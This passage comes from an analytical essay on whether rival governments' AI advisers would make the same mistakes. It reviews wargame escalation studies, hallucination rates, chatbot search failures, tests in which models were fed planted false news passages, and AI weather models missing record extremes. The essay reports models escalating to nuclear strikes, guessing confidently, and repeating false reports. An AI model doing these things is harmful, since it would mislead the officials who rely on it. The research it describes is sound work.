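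The instructions a government writes for its adviser also matter. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used one small model, Mistral-7B, to repeat the neutral version of the eight-nation wargame by Rivera, Schneider and colleagues. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation, and ran each version ten times.

| Change to the model's settings or instructions | Average escalation score | Reduction |
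|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Less randomness | 3.96 | 38% |
| Almost no randomness | 3.33 | 48% |
| Think privately about balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Think privately about how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The added instructions made up fewer than 50 of the prompt's roughly 1,800 words. By contrast, a short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. With the de-escalation instruction, the model took no nuclear actions, although tension still rose over the fourteen simulated days.

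Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model in one game is weak support for that conclusion. Their result shows how easily two governments could end up with different advisers. If one ministry tells its model to look for ways to de-escalate and the other doesn't, their advice may differ even if they run identical software. This source of variety disappears if both copy the same recommended instruction.

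Elbaum and Panter also describe a study in which Jensen and colleagues compared seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and chance doesn't explain the gap because randomness was set to zero for both. The models were most aggressive when they played the United States or the United Kingdom, so telling an adviser which country it serves may be enough to change its advice.

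### Admitting ignorance or guessing

Current models differ widely in how they respond when they don't know a fact. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, on which a model can decline to answer. The researchers' company, Artificial Analysis, reports a "hallucination rate" for each model, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. This is roughly how often a model guesses when it doesn't know.

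Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts the rate on the October 2026 version of the test at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly than Astra, but Astra guesses much more often than the Gemini models when it doesn't know the answer.

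Suppose two governments each ask 100 questions that neither adviser can answer. An adviser like Gemini 4 Argon would give about 4 false answers, and one like GPT-6.2 Astra about 59. Both governments could then receive a false answer to the same question at most 4 times. If both advisers were like Astra, it would happen about 35 times if they guessed independently, and up to 59 times if they guessed on the same questions. Even then, the false answers might differ. (This is only an illustration, because each model's rate comes from the questions that it missed, and the models didn't all miss the same ones.)

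The gap between developers could close quickly. On an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A ministry that upgrades its adviser may therefore get one that behaves quite differently.

The test covers established facts, but a crisis depends largely on judgments that have no reference answer. A model that declines to name an obscure chemical may still confidently predict what a foreign president will do.

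### Wrong together, in different directions

Two advisers whose errors scatter can still be wrong at the same time. Suppose they forecast how long wars will last, and each is off by one week in familiar wars and by twenty in strange ones. In each war, a separate coin toss for each adviser decides whether its forecast is too long or too short. Over many wars, the correlation between their errors is zero. Yet, as with Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function, they make all their large errors in the same wars, because the strangeness of the war determines the size of both errors.

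Even if the two advisers' errors were as independent as two fair coin flips, they would go in the same direction half the time. Both governments would expect far too short a war in a quarter of novel crises, and far too long a war in another quarter. A bias that both advisers share would raise one of these figures and lower the other.

Payne's models sometimes erred in the same direction even though their averages differed. In games with a deadline, they identified signs of danger but still predicted restraint. Claude and Gemini both made this mistake about GPT-5.2. Gemini predicted a conventional mobilization on the turn when GPT-5.2 chose a broad nuclear campaign. Claude, which was winning, predicted a nuclear demonstration just before GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won.

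The models also all avoided giving ground. Eight of the 30 options involved doing so, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. Even if these models had given two governments quite different plans for winning, they would not have advised either one to concede.

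## The view that live information closes the gap

A government can supplement what its adviser learned in training by connecting the model to a search engine and to its own intelligence reports, and it can replace the model when a newer one comes out. The adviser would then be like an official who was on holiday when the crisis began and has to read the files. Two rival advisers might well share a cutoff, but both would have reports of the morning's events by lunchtime.

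In the strongest version of this view, a model needs only general skills, such as reading and comparing reports, and doesn't have to remember recent facts. Those skills don't go out of date in a few months.

### Search, further training and replacement

Retrieval is the fastest way to give a model new information. When an official asks a question, software checks whether the model needs outside information. If it does, the model writes a search query, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages or documents. The software adds passages from some of them to the prompt, and the model answers using those passages and what it learned in training. The model's weights don't change, so the software has to find the passages again for the next official who asks. The same method works on a classified archive.

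Developers can also train a finished model further on newer text. Öncel and colleagues got small gains this way, and two of their results make those gains less useful to a ministry. Across 191 comparisons, the models lost about six previously correct answers for every ten new ones they gained. Scores also rose by an average of 0.028 on questions from pages that appeared after the new training text ended, which is about two-thirds of the gain on the main set of later events. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from something other than knowledge of the events.

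Further training has practical advantages. In the two models the team tracked, scores stopped improving within the first third of the run, and training a small add-on to the weights worked about as well as changing all of them. A ministry could train such an add-on on its own reports every few weeks and remove it if it did harm. However, the models with the most original training tended to learn the least from further training, so frontier models may benefit less.

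The remaining option is to install a newer model. In a memo signed on January 9, the secretary of the American Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, ordered its AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. Vendors' ability to do this is to be a primary criterion in future purchases. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts this target with the 18 months Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available in the government's top-secret cloud. The new models would reach many people, since over 1.6 million of the department's personnel used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in the first six months, according to the Department of War.

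Even if the department meets this target, its advisers' training data will be months old, because the 30 days are added to the delay between cutoff and release. The total could reach about three months for Claude Fable 5.1 and 17 months for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If both sides replaced their models this quickly, their shared blind periods would be shorter, but their advisers might also become more alike, because both would be trained on the public record up to about the same recent date. Both would still depend on retrieval for information about the crisis itself.

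### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On January 3, 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Perplexity, a search product built on language models, also denied it and suggested the claims came from misinformation. Claude at first had no information about a capture, then searched the web and reported it. Google's Gemini also reported it.

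Wired blamed the knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. But ChatGPT could search the web, and when researchers at Columbia's Tow Center asked it the same question on January 5, it searched and answered correctly. As CJR explains, searching costs money and takes time, so an automatic system decides which questions need it. AI companies don't disclose how these systems work. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing power to it.

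The two failures therefore probably had different technical causes, but both products gave the same false answer because Maduro was still president in their training data. Two governments' advisers could make the same error if neither searched.

A model can also find the news but not rely on it. In a separate test reported in Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026), ChatGPT found reports of the capture but called them speculative, while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed it.

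The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, concluded that using language models to plot strategy in a war is "laughable," but this case doesn't support so strong a conclusion. OpenAI had apparently fixed the failure by the time he tried ChatGPT, a couple of hours after reading about it. A ministry could also prevent this failure by making its adviser search every time. And no foreign minister would have needed a chatbot to learn of Maduro's capture. But the same failure would do more harm if the change were less public, such as the appointment of a new commander at a missile base.

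### How well search works on ordinary news

A larger test the following month gave the view much better support. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks, drawn from same-day BBC reports in six languages. Four of the chatbots got more than 90% right, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6%. With search turned off, accuracy on the North American questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points.

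Those scores somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because each question came with five possible answers. In a one-day check without the options, accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower. Still, models with no training data about the day's events answered most questions about them correctly, roughly as this view predicts for recent events.

When the chatbots were wrong, the cause was usually the search. They found nothing useful in 39% of the errors and misread a correct source in only 3%. In another 33%, they used a source on the same subject that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but a model answered from English-language sources, which put the figure at 10–12%.

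Suzgun and colleagues found similar wrong substitutions in models from all four companies they tested. Every model also did worst in Hindi, where they averaged 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. This matches the pattern described by Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function, except that the difficulty is now in the search rather than the training data. The team sent all its queries from American servers, which may have made English sources more prominent. Two governments asking about a remote border district could both get their answers from the same English summary.

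The chatbots did draw on different websites. Grok 4 attributed 28.5% of its answers to the BBC, GPT-5 only 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet none. But GPT-5 and Claude still got 85% and 90% of the questions right, so the same facts must have been available elsewhere. News outlets often repeat one another, so two advisers that cite different pages may still depend on one original report.

Search also gave much less protection when the question contained a mistake. In one example, the BBC had described the nine victims of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and the altered question asked about the six survivors. Across four chatbots, such changes reduced accuracy from 88–96% to 19–70%. GPT-5 accepted the false premises 64% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20%. An official who asks why a rival has closed its border may get a plausible explanation even if the border is open. If the same rumor has reached both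 capitals, both advisers could confirm it.

### One false report

Retrieval can also find a false page. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested how six models handle this, using 3,629 questions about dated events. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote three short passages in the style of a news report. One supported the right answer, one supported a particular wrong answer, and one didn't contain an answer. For example, when the question was whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020, the false passage named Julian Castro instead of Xavier Becerra.

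Each model received one passage at a time. The baseline prompt contained a warning that the passage might be incorrect, along with instructions to use both the passage and the model's own knowledge and to give the answer it judged correct if the two conflicted. The earlier events occurred between January 2020 and April 2024, before the models' cutoffs, and the later ones between November 2024 and April 2026.

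| Model | Gave the planted answer, earlier events | Gave the planted answer, later events | Right without any passage, later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% | 94.1% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% | 4.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% | 1.8% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not tested | 71.6% | 1.8% |

The models knew almost nothing about events after the cutoff, as the last column shows, so they had little with which to contradict the false passages. This may be why the passages were more effective for those events. Results on the earlier questions support this explanation, since GPT-5.1 gave the planted answer on 33% of those it could answer unaided and 76% of those it couldn't.

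For the later events, most models were more likely to repeat a false passage than to answer correctly from a true one. DeepSeek-V3, for example, got 83% right with the true passages. A model with no knowledge of an event can judge a report about it only by how plausible it sounds.

The results also show how one bad report can cause a shared error. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and GPT-5.1, an American one, read the same false passages. They gave the planted answer on 93.4% and 92.0% of the later questions, so they must have given the same wrong answer on at least 85.4% of them (93.4 + 92.0 − 100). On questions about earlier events, GPT-5.1 gave the planted answer at most 42.7% of the time, so the overlap can't have been higher than that. In this test, the models' own knowledge kept them from making the same mistake, but they had hardly any knowledge of events after the cutoff.

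When the passage contained no answer, the models behaved less alike. On the later events, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer 81% of these questions, while GPT-4.1 Mini declined 27%. Two advisers may therefore differ more when news reports lack the answer than when they give a wrong one.

Lai and Huang tested whether better instructions would help by telling the models to check whether the passage was trustworthy, but also to treat it as their main source. With this prompt, o4-mini gave the planted answer more often on the later events, 94.2% of the time. Claude's rate fell to 60.9%, mostly because it declined to answer more often. It also declined more often when the passage was true, which lowered its accuracy in those cases from 71.6% to 56.0%.

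Another prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the models to trust their own knowledge over it. This worked well on the earlier events, where it restored 546 of the 552 correct GPT-5.1 answers that the checking prompt had turned into planted ones. But on 902 of the later questions, where the model had no knowledge of its own to trust, it reduced o4-mini's rate only from 82.3% to 75.2%.

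These results don't show that a real adviser would believe nine in ten false reports. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more skeptical. The passages named no source, and the models couldn't check them against other reports. A person who had been out of contact for a year would probably believe a single plausible news report too. A normal news feed contains many reports, some of which would contradict a false one. The test most closely resembles the first hours of a crisis, when there may be only one account of what happened.

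### From shared training data to shared reports

Chatbots with web access can still repeat false reports. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a false claim spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked 11 leading chatbots about the claim six days after it first appeared, and six repeated it as fact. A government that believed them would have wrongly thought that China was giving Iran military aid.

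The other five chatbots didn't repeat the claim, so chatbots with a common source of information don't necessarily make the same error. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, repeated false news claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. It used only ten claims, all already spreading online, so the rate for ordinary news is probably much lower.

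Live information removes one shared cause of error, that neither adviser learned about an event in training, but it can create another if both read the same false report. It is still usually worth having, since most news reports are roughly true, and a true report can correct both advisers at once. But a government can't judge how likely its adviser is to share a rival's mistake just by comparing cutoffs or training data. It would also have to know what the rival's adviser reads.

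Separate intelligence should make shared errors less likely. Suppose state A's satellites photograph state B's tanks leaving their barracks. B's adviser knows from B's military orders that the tanks are on an exercise and will be back on Friday, while A's adviser has only the photographs. A's adviser may wrongly predict an attack, but B's won't. The two governments then don't share an error about B's plans, though they may disagree dangerously about them.

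Deliberate deception has a similar effect. If B plants a false report, B's government can tell its own adviser that the report is false, but a third country or a terrorist group could mislead both sides by planting one. The risk is probably greatest early on, before either side's intelligence services have much to add to the public reports.

### Whether forecasts move far enough

An adviser that finds and accepts a true report may still change its forecast by the wrong amount. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* using EvolveCast, a set of 1,613 pairs of forecasting questions and news items. The questions came from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Six small models each gave a forecast before and after seeing a news item, and the researchers compared each change with the change in the Metaculus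 crowd's forecast.

The researchers concluded that the models often moved in the right direction but much too little, though the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The models' stated forecasts matched the crowd's direction (up, down or unchanged) only 22% to 35% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. When the researchers asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best model reached 49%. Jhang (2026) points out in *Hearsay or Fact?* that the main text of the researchers' paper doesn't directly compare how far the models' forecasts moved with how far people's did.

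The scale may also have hidden some changes in the models' forecasts. The models answered with a number from 1 to 10, so one whose estimate rose from 60% to 65% might have had to answer 6 both times. The researchers counted even a one-percentage-point change in the crowd's forecast.

Another result is more worrying for an adviser with a constant news feed. The models did no better when given every news item since the question opened instead of only the latest, and the two larger models did slightly worse. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models gave old and new items equal weight or that the longer text distracted them. But the largest model had only 8 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about the models governments would use.

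Newer models respond to evidence. Jhang tested 15 setups, some of which used GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on everyday inferences. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water festival nearby. One new sentence moved the models' probabilities in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average. In 13 of the 15 setups, the movement was 2 to 9 points smaller when the sentence began "Someone said that" than when the prompt presented it as something the model had learned. Some discount for hearsay is sensible, but nobody knows how large any of these movements should be, because the questions have no agreed probabilities.

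In other tasks, models overreact to new information. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) had models choose which laboratory experiments to try next, and all of them overreacted to a similar degree. In the games in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models at first updated roughly as probability theory requires, but did so less well as the games went on, which suggests that the length of the task matters too. A crisis that lasts for weeks might cause the same problem, unless officials start a fresh session with a summary of the reports so far.

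Models also differ in how much they respond to news. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) compared how headlines changed people's and models' beliefs. GPT-5.2's changes were closest in size to people's, while Google's Gemma's were smaller. So there is no good evidence that all models underreact to news. Models' forecasts during the 2026 Middle East war, made with news supplied to them, are a more direct test.

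The difference matters when both advisers read the same true report. Suppose both start with a 10% chance of an attack, and the report is nine times as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:9 to 9:9, so the new estimate should be 50%. If both advisers raise their estimates only half as much as they should, both estimate 30%, and the two governments are equally slow to see the danger. If one adviser does that and the other overreacts and estimates 70%, they end up 40 points apart after reading the same report.

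## The view that a surprise defeats any forecaster, with evidence from AI weather models

Two advisers can read every true report, update their forecasts by exactly the right amount, and still be wrong together. A surprise is an event that sound judgment considered unlikely, so when one happens, every sound forecaster has given it a low probability and erred in the same direction. On this view, rival advisers can fail together without sharing a cutoff, archive or defect, and improving them would not prevent it.

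### Why intelligence failures keep happening

Political scientists debated this about human analysts long before AI. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts 1978) argued that no reorganization can prevent failures of strategic intelligence, because the evidence is ambiguous, reforms decay, and many proposed cures, such as always assuming the worst, create new problems. Israel's military command, for instance, thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when it came. After being wrong in May, the chief of staff complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers.

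Betts blamed the major failures mainly on leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, describes the resulting paradox that accurate signals are always available before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable. An AI adviser would remove some of the causes. When Betts briefly worked on the staff of the National Security Council, he never had time to read all the intelligence relevant to his job, which a language model could read in minutes. But the evidence would be just as ambiguous, and leaders could dismiss the model too.

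One of Betts's footnotes repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 and every year denied the predictions of war that people brought him. "I was only wrong twice," he supposedly said, which means he was right in 46 years out of 48 and missed the two world wars. A German official with the same habit would have had much the same record, even if the two had read none of the same books.

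### The forecaster's dilemma

The Foreign Office man may have been a poor forecaster, but perfect forecasters can also fail together. Suppose two advisers both give a 5% chance to each of 1,000 possible attacks, and both are perfectly calibrated, so events they rate at 5% happen 5% of the time.

| Outcome | Cases | Each adviser's signed error | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 50 | −0.95 | −47.5 |
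| No attack | 950 | +0.05 | +47.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 0 on average | 0 |

In the 50 attacks, both advisers are wrong by 95 points in the same direction. An inquiry into only those attacks would conclude that the advisers shared a dangerous blind spot. Over all 1,000 cases, neither adviser is biased, but their errors have a correlation of 1, the highest possible, because they made the same forecasts and faced the same outcomes.

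Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this distortion in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. Judging forecasters only by the catastrophes that happened rewards anyone who always predicts catastrophe. An adviser that gave an 80% chance of attack every time would be off by 20 points in the 50 cases where an attack came, but by 80 points in the other 950.

Lerch and colleagues showed the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information. Another, the "extremist", had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all outcomes, the first forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. On roughly the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 against 1.35.

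Forecasters have suffered from this kind of judgment. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015. The opposite mistake is to admire whoever happened to predict the disaster. In a later book, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2007), Betts writes that nonexperts may do better than experts in unusual situations. That may be true, but if enough nonexperts make predictions, one of them will have predicted almost any event that happens.

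The remedy is to score probabilities over all cases, including those in which nothing happened. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so a lower score is better. The calibrated advisers score 0.0475 and the one that always forecasts 80% scores 0.61. Statisticians can give extra weight to extreme outcomes, as long as they still include the uneventful cases.

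A shared defect would then show up as a gap between the forecasts and how often attacks happened. If both advisers put the risk at 5% and attacks followed 15% of the time, both would be underestimating it. But it would take many forecasts to notice. If a government had only 20 such forecasts, the chance that exactly two would be followed by attacks is 19% if the true risk was 5%, and 23% if it was 15%. Seeing two attacks would therefore give the government almost no evidence about whether its adviser was underestimating the risk.

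### Weather models that learned from one archive

Weather forecasters have far more cases, including unprecedented ones. They also have AI models from rival countries that learned from the same archive, ERA5. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts made this reconstruction of the world's past weather by combining old observations with a physics-based model. GraphCast comes from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from the Chinese company Huawei, and FuXi from Fudan University in Shanghai. Each model uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state some hours later, then uses that prediction to make the next one. Their developers didn't build in any laws of physics.

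Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested the three models on weather more extreme than any in the archive from 1979 to 2017. For each location on land and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in those years, then looked for later readings that broke these records. The 2020 data contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These came from far fewer separate events, because one heatwave breaks records at many neighboring locations. The version of GraphCast they used for 2020 had training data through 2019, which may have included some comparable extremes.

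In ordinary weather, GraphCast and FuXi mostly forecast temperature better than HRES, the European Centre's physics-based model, and all three AI models forecast wind better. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast range, with its largest lead at short range. The AI models underestimated the heat in hot records and the cold in cold ones. Dumé (2026), in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*, describes them as erring "on the side of normality".

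Their errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if each model had a soft cap near the most extreme value in its training data. HRES's errors were more evenly split between too high and too low. Models from rival countries, trained on one archive, erred in the same direction, which looks like what the first view predicts.

Zhang and colleagues add that the AI models tended to make errors on the same events, perhaps because of their common training data. But the correlation they calculated compares the models' forecasts, not their errors, based on whether each model predicted a record at each place and time. Two models that both correctly predicted a record would also raise the correlation.

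Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, measured shared errors more directly. They ran ten AI weather models of very different designs, from American, Chinese and European developers, on 30 dates. The models shared about 50% of the variation in their forecast errors one day ahead and about 60% five days ahead. The common archive may be responsible, but so may the weather itself, since a change that nobody could foresee makes every forecast wrong in the same direction. The study left out physics-based models such as HRES, which could have helped to separate the two causes. If HRES had shared as much of the error, the archive would probably not be the main reason.

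There is better evidence that data can give different models a common flaw. Tiny disturbances in the real atmosphere grow very quickly, which is known as the butterfly effect. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that AI weather models of several designs lack this effect, and traced the cause to training data that omit small, fast processes. They also compared versions of Pangu-Weather with time steps of 24 hours and one hour. Disturbances grew much faster in the one-hour version, as they should, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. Developers who want accurate forecasts therefore have a reason to keep the flaw.

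Zhang and colleagues had chosen their cases by outcome, so the forecaster's dilemma could have distorted their results, and they ran two checks. First, they chose cases by forecast instead, keeping those in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one followed. HRES still had smaller errors. Second, they counted false alarms as well as missed records. For any given share of records caught, a larger share of HRES's warnings were correct.

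### How an average misses the extremes

Those checks don't answer the main objection, which is about what a single forecast means. Developers train models like GraphCast to minimize squared error. Suppose there is a 70% chance that tomorrow's temperature will be 34°C and a 30% chance that it will be 42°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the weighted average, 36.4°C, even though that temperature will not occur.

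If the old record is 40°C, this forecast is 5.6 degrees too low whenever the record falls and 2.4 degrees too high whenever it doesn't. Over all days the errors cancel out. Two models trained in this way would both forecast 36.4°C and would miss every record in the same direction. (The drift toward a default answer that Kang and colleagues measured is different, because there the network stops making proper use of its input.)

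Errors that grow with the margin don't prove that a model has a cap, either. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, show why. Let μ be the best possible average forecast of a temperature Z, and keep only the cases in which Z turns out to be above a threshold u. The average error on those cases is:

μ − (average of Z when Z > u)

This is always negative, because the selection excludes the lower outcomes that also went into μ. Raising u excludes more of them, so the error gets larger or stays the same. Suppose μ is 36°C and the possible temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The forecast is then on average 3.1 degrees too low on days above 38°C, 4.7 degrees too low on days above 40°C, and 6.6 degrees too low on days above 42°C. The error grows almost linearly, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues, even though no better average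 forecast exists. The real models may still have a cap, but this pattern isn't good evidence of one.

HRES simulates one possible future rather than averaging several, so in the first example it would forecast either 34°C or 42°C. That makes it look good on days selected because they were extreme.

The choice of reference data also matters. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 but scored HRES against the European Centre's operational analysis, which is HRES's own starting point. They also ran a second test with a common reference, but that reference was the operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar test on a coarser grid and scored every model against both references. On heat records two days ahead, GraphCast's typical error was 1.4 degrees with either reference, while HRES's was 2.3 degrees against ERA5 and 0.9 against the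 operational analysis, so which model did better depended on the reference. For observed wind records in the same test, HRES had smaller errors with either reference, so that part of the original finding is more robust.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, tried to compare the models fairly by turning each single forecast into a set of probabilities, based on the weather that had followed high and low forecasts from the same model. If temperatures of around 39°C usually follow a model's forecast of 37°C, the method corrects for that. They then scored about 20 million cases for each variable and forecast range. In most settings GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes, including records.

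They fitted the correction to the same year they scored, so the result measures how much information the forecasts contained, which is more than a forecaster could have extracted at the time. Still, the result means a forecast can be consistently too low and very useful to someone who knows its track record.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

Newer AI weather models produce an ensemble, a set of several dozen forecasts for the same day. If 3 of 60 forecasts break the record, the ensemble gives a 5% chance of breaking it. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same archive.

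*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) presents evidence against this view for heat. It compares two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. It also includes a version of the physics-based ensemble that the researchers statistically corrected using its errors in 2018 and 2019.

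| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 24% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | 21% |
| Physics-based | 39–45% | Baseline |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |

The first column shows how many records each ensemble gave no chance of happening, and the ranges cover forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead. For example, 12 hours before London broke its temperature record on July 19, 2022, every forecast in the physics-based ensemble was still too low, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one. Even a perfect ensemble would miss some records like this, because looking only at record-breaking days selects for surprises.

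Wessel and colleagues also found that HRES forecast hotter temperatures than the average of the physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of record cases. They conclude that HRES does well on records because it doesn't average, and that these results don't show it forecasts better.

The AI ensembles' lead was smaller at weather stations, where 50–52% of records were hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. A forecast for a square 28 kilometers wide can't match every thermometer in it, which probably explains some of these misses. The study covers only temperature in a single year. Both AI models come from Google, so the study can't show whether rival developers' ensembles would miss the same records.

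Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles from several research groups. Measured against ERA5, all four scored better than the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records, but results for wind were mixed. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat records two days ahead came from giving less probability to records that never occurred, and it did hardly any better when a record did occur. A government that mainly wants warning of real attacks would therefore gain less from such an adviser than it might expect from the score, although fewer false alarms might have helped Israel's chief of staff in 1973.

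The four ensembles also erred in different directions on the most extreme heat, far beyond the old local records. U-Cast and GenCast-mini forecast such heat more than twice as often as it occurred, while WeatherNext 2 and ArchesWeatherGen forecast it only about two-thirds as often as it occurred. All four were trained on ERA5, though WeatherNext 2 was also trained on other data. This is weak evidence, because there were only 28 cases this extreme and some probably came from the same heatwave, but it fits the view that errors scatter where the archive has no examples.

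### How far the comparison carries to crises

The weather studies show that models trained on the same archive can err in the same direction even when none of them is defective, and that asking for probabilities can reveal risks that a single forecast omits. They provide much weaker evidence about how well an AI adviser would do in an unprecedented crisis.

The laws of physics still hold in a record heatwave, and a local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because it resembled past extremes in other regions. A coup may likewise resemble coups in other countries, but no country has been through a nuclear exchange that a model could learn from. Nor does anyone have equations for how governments behave, so officials can't check an adviser's forecasts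 against an equivalent of HRES, a physics-based weather model. Correcting those forecasts statistically would also be hard, because Wessel and colleagues needed two years of past forecasts for every location to correct weather forecasts this way.

Weather models also start from a fairly complete picture of the atmosphere, whereas Betts's later book compares soldiers and intelligence officers to players of Kriegspiel, a version of chess in which players can't see their opponent's pieces. The opponent also adapts. An attacker can choose a plan because the other side thinks it unlikely, and if both sides' advisers learned from the same public record, the attacker can use its own adviser to find such plans. But such an attack surprises only the victim. Both governments can be surprised at once only by an event that neither planned, such as an accident, an attack by a third country or a war that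 lasts much longer than either expected.

Language models don't have the averaging problem in the same form, because they learn by predicting text, and an average of two sentences isn't a useful prediction. Officials can bring the problem back by asking for a single answer. If two advisers each see a 5% risk that a third country will attack, and officials ask whether it will, both advisers will probably say no. If the officials ask for a probability instead, both governments learn of the risk and can take precautions that are worthwhile even at 5%. Suppose that moving aircraft out of range costs $1 million, and that leaving them in place during an attack costs $100 million. Moving them is then worthwhile whenever the risk is above 1%, so both governments can prepare for an attack that both consider unlikely.

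They still need to know whether events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. This is harder to check than in weather forecasting because a warning can change the outcome. Betts cites the historian Avi Shlaim's point that an attacker may cancel an attack once the other side expects it, so a successful warning looks like a false one. If an adviser gives a 60% chance of an attack and no attack comes after the government reinforces its border, nobody can be sure whether the adviser was wrong or the reinforcements worked.

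## How far language models' errors coincide, including on the 2026 Middle East war

Most of the evidence on whether language models make the same mistakes comes from multiple-choice exams. Exams are quite unlike crises, but they can reveal more about shared errors than yes-or-no forecasts, which have only one wrong answer. Two models that miss a four-option question can choose different wrong answers, so if they keep choosing the same one, their errors probably have a common cause.

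### The same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on two public leaderboards of test scores. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

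These percentages cover only the questions that both models missed, so they measure how similar the two models' errors are, not how often both fail.

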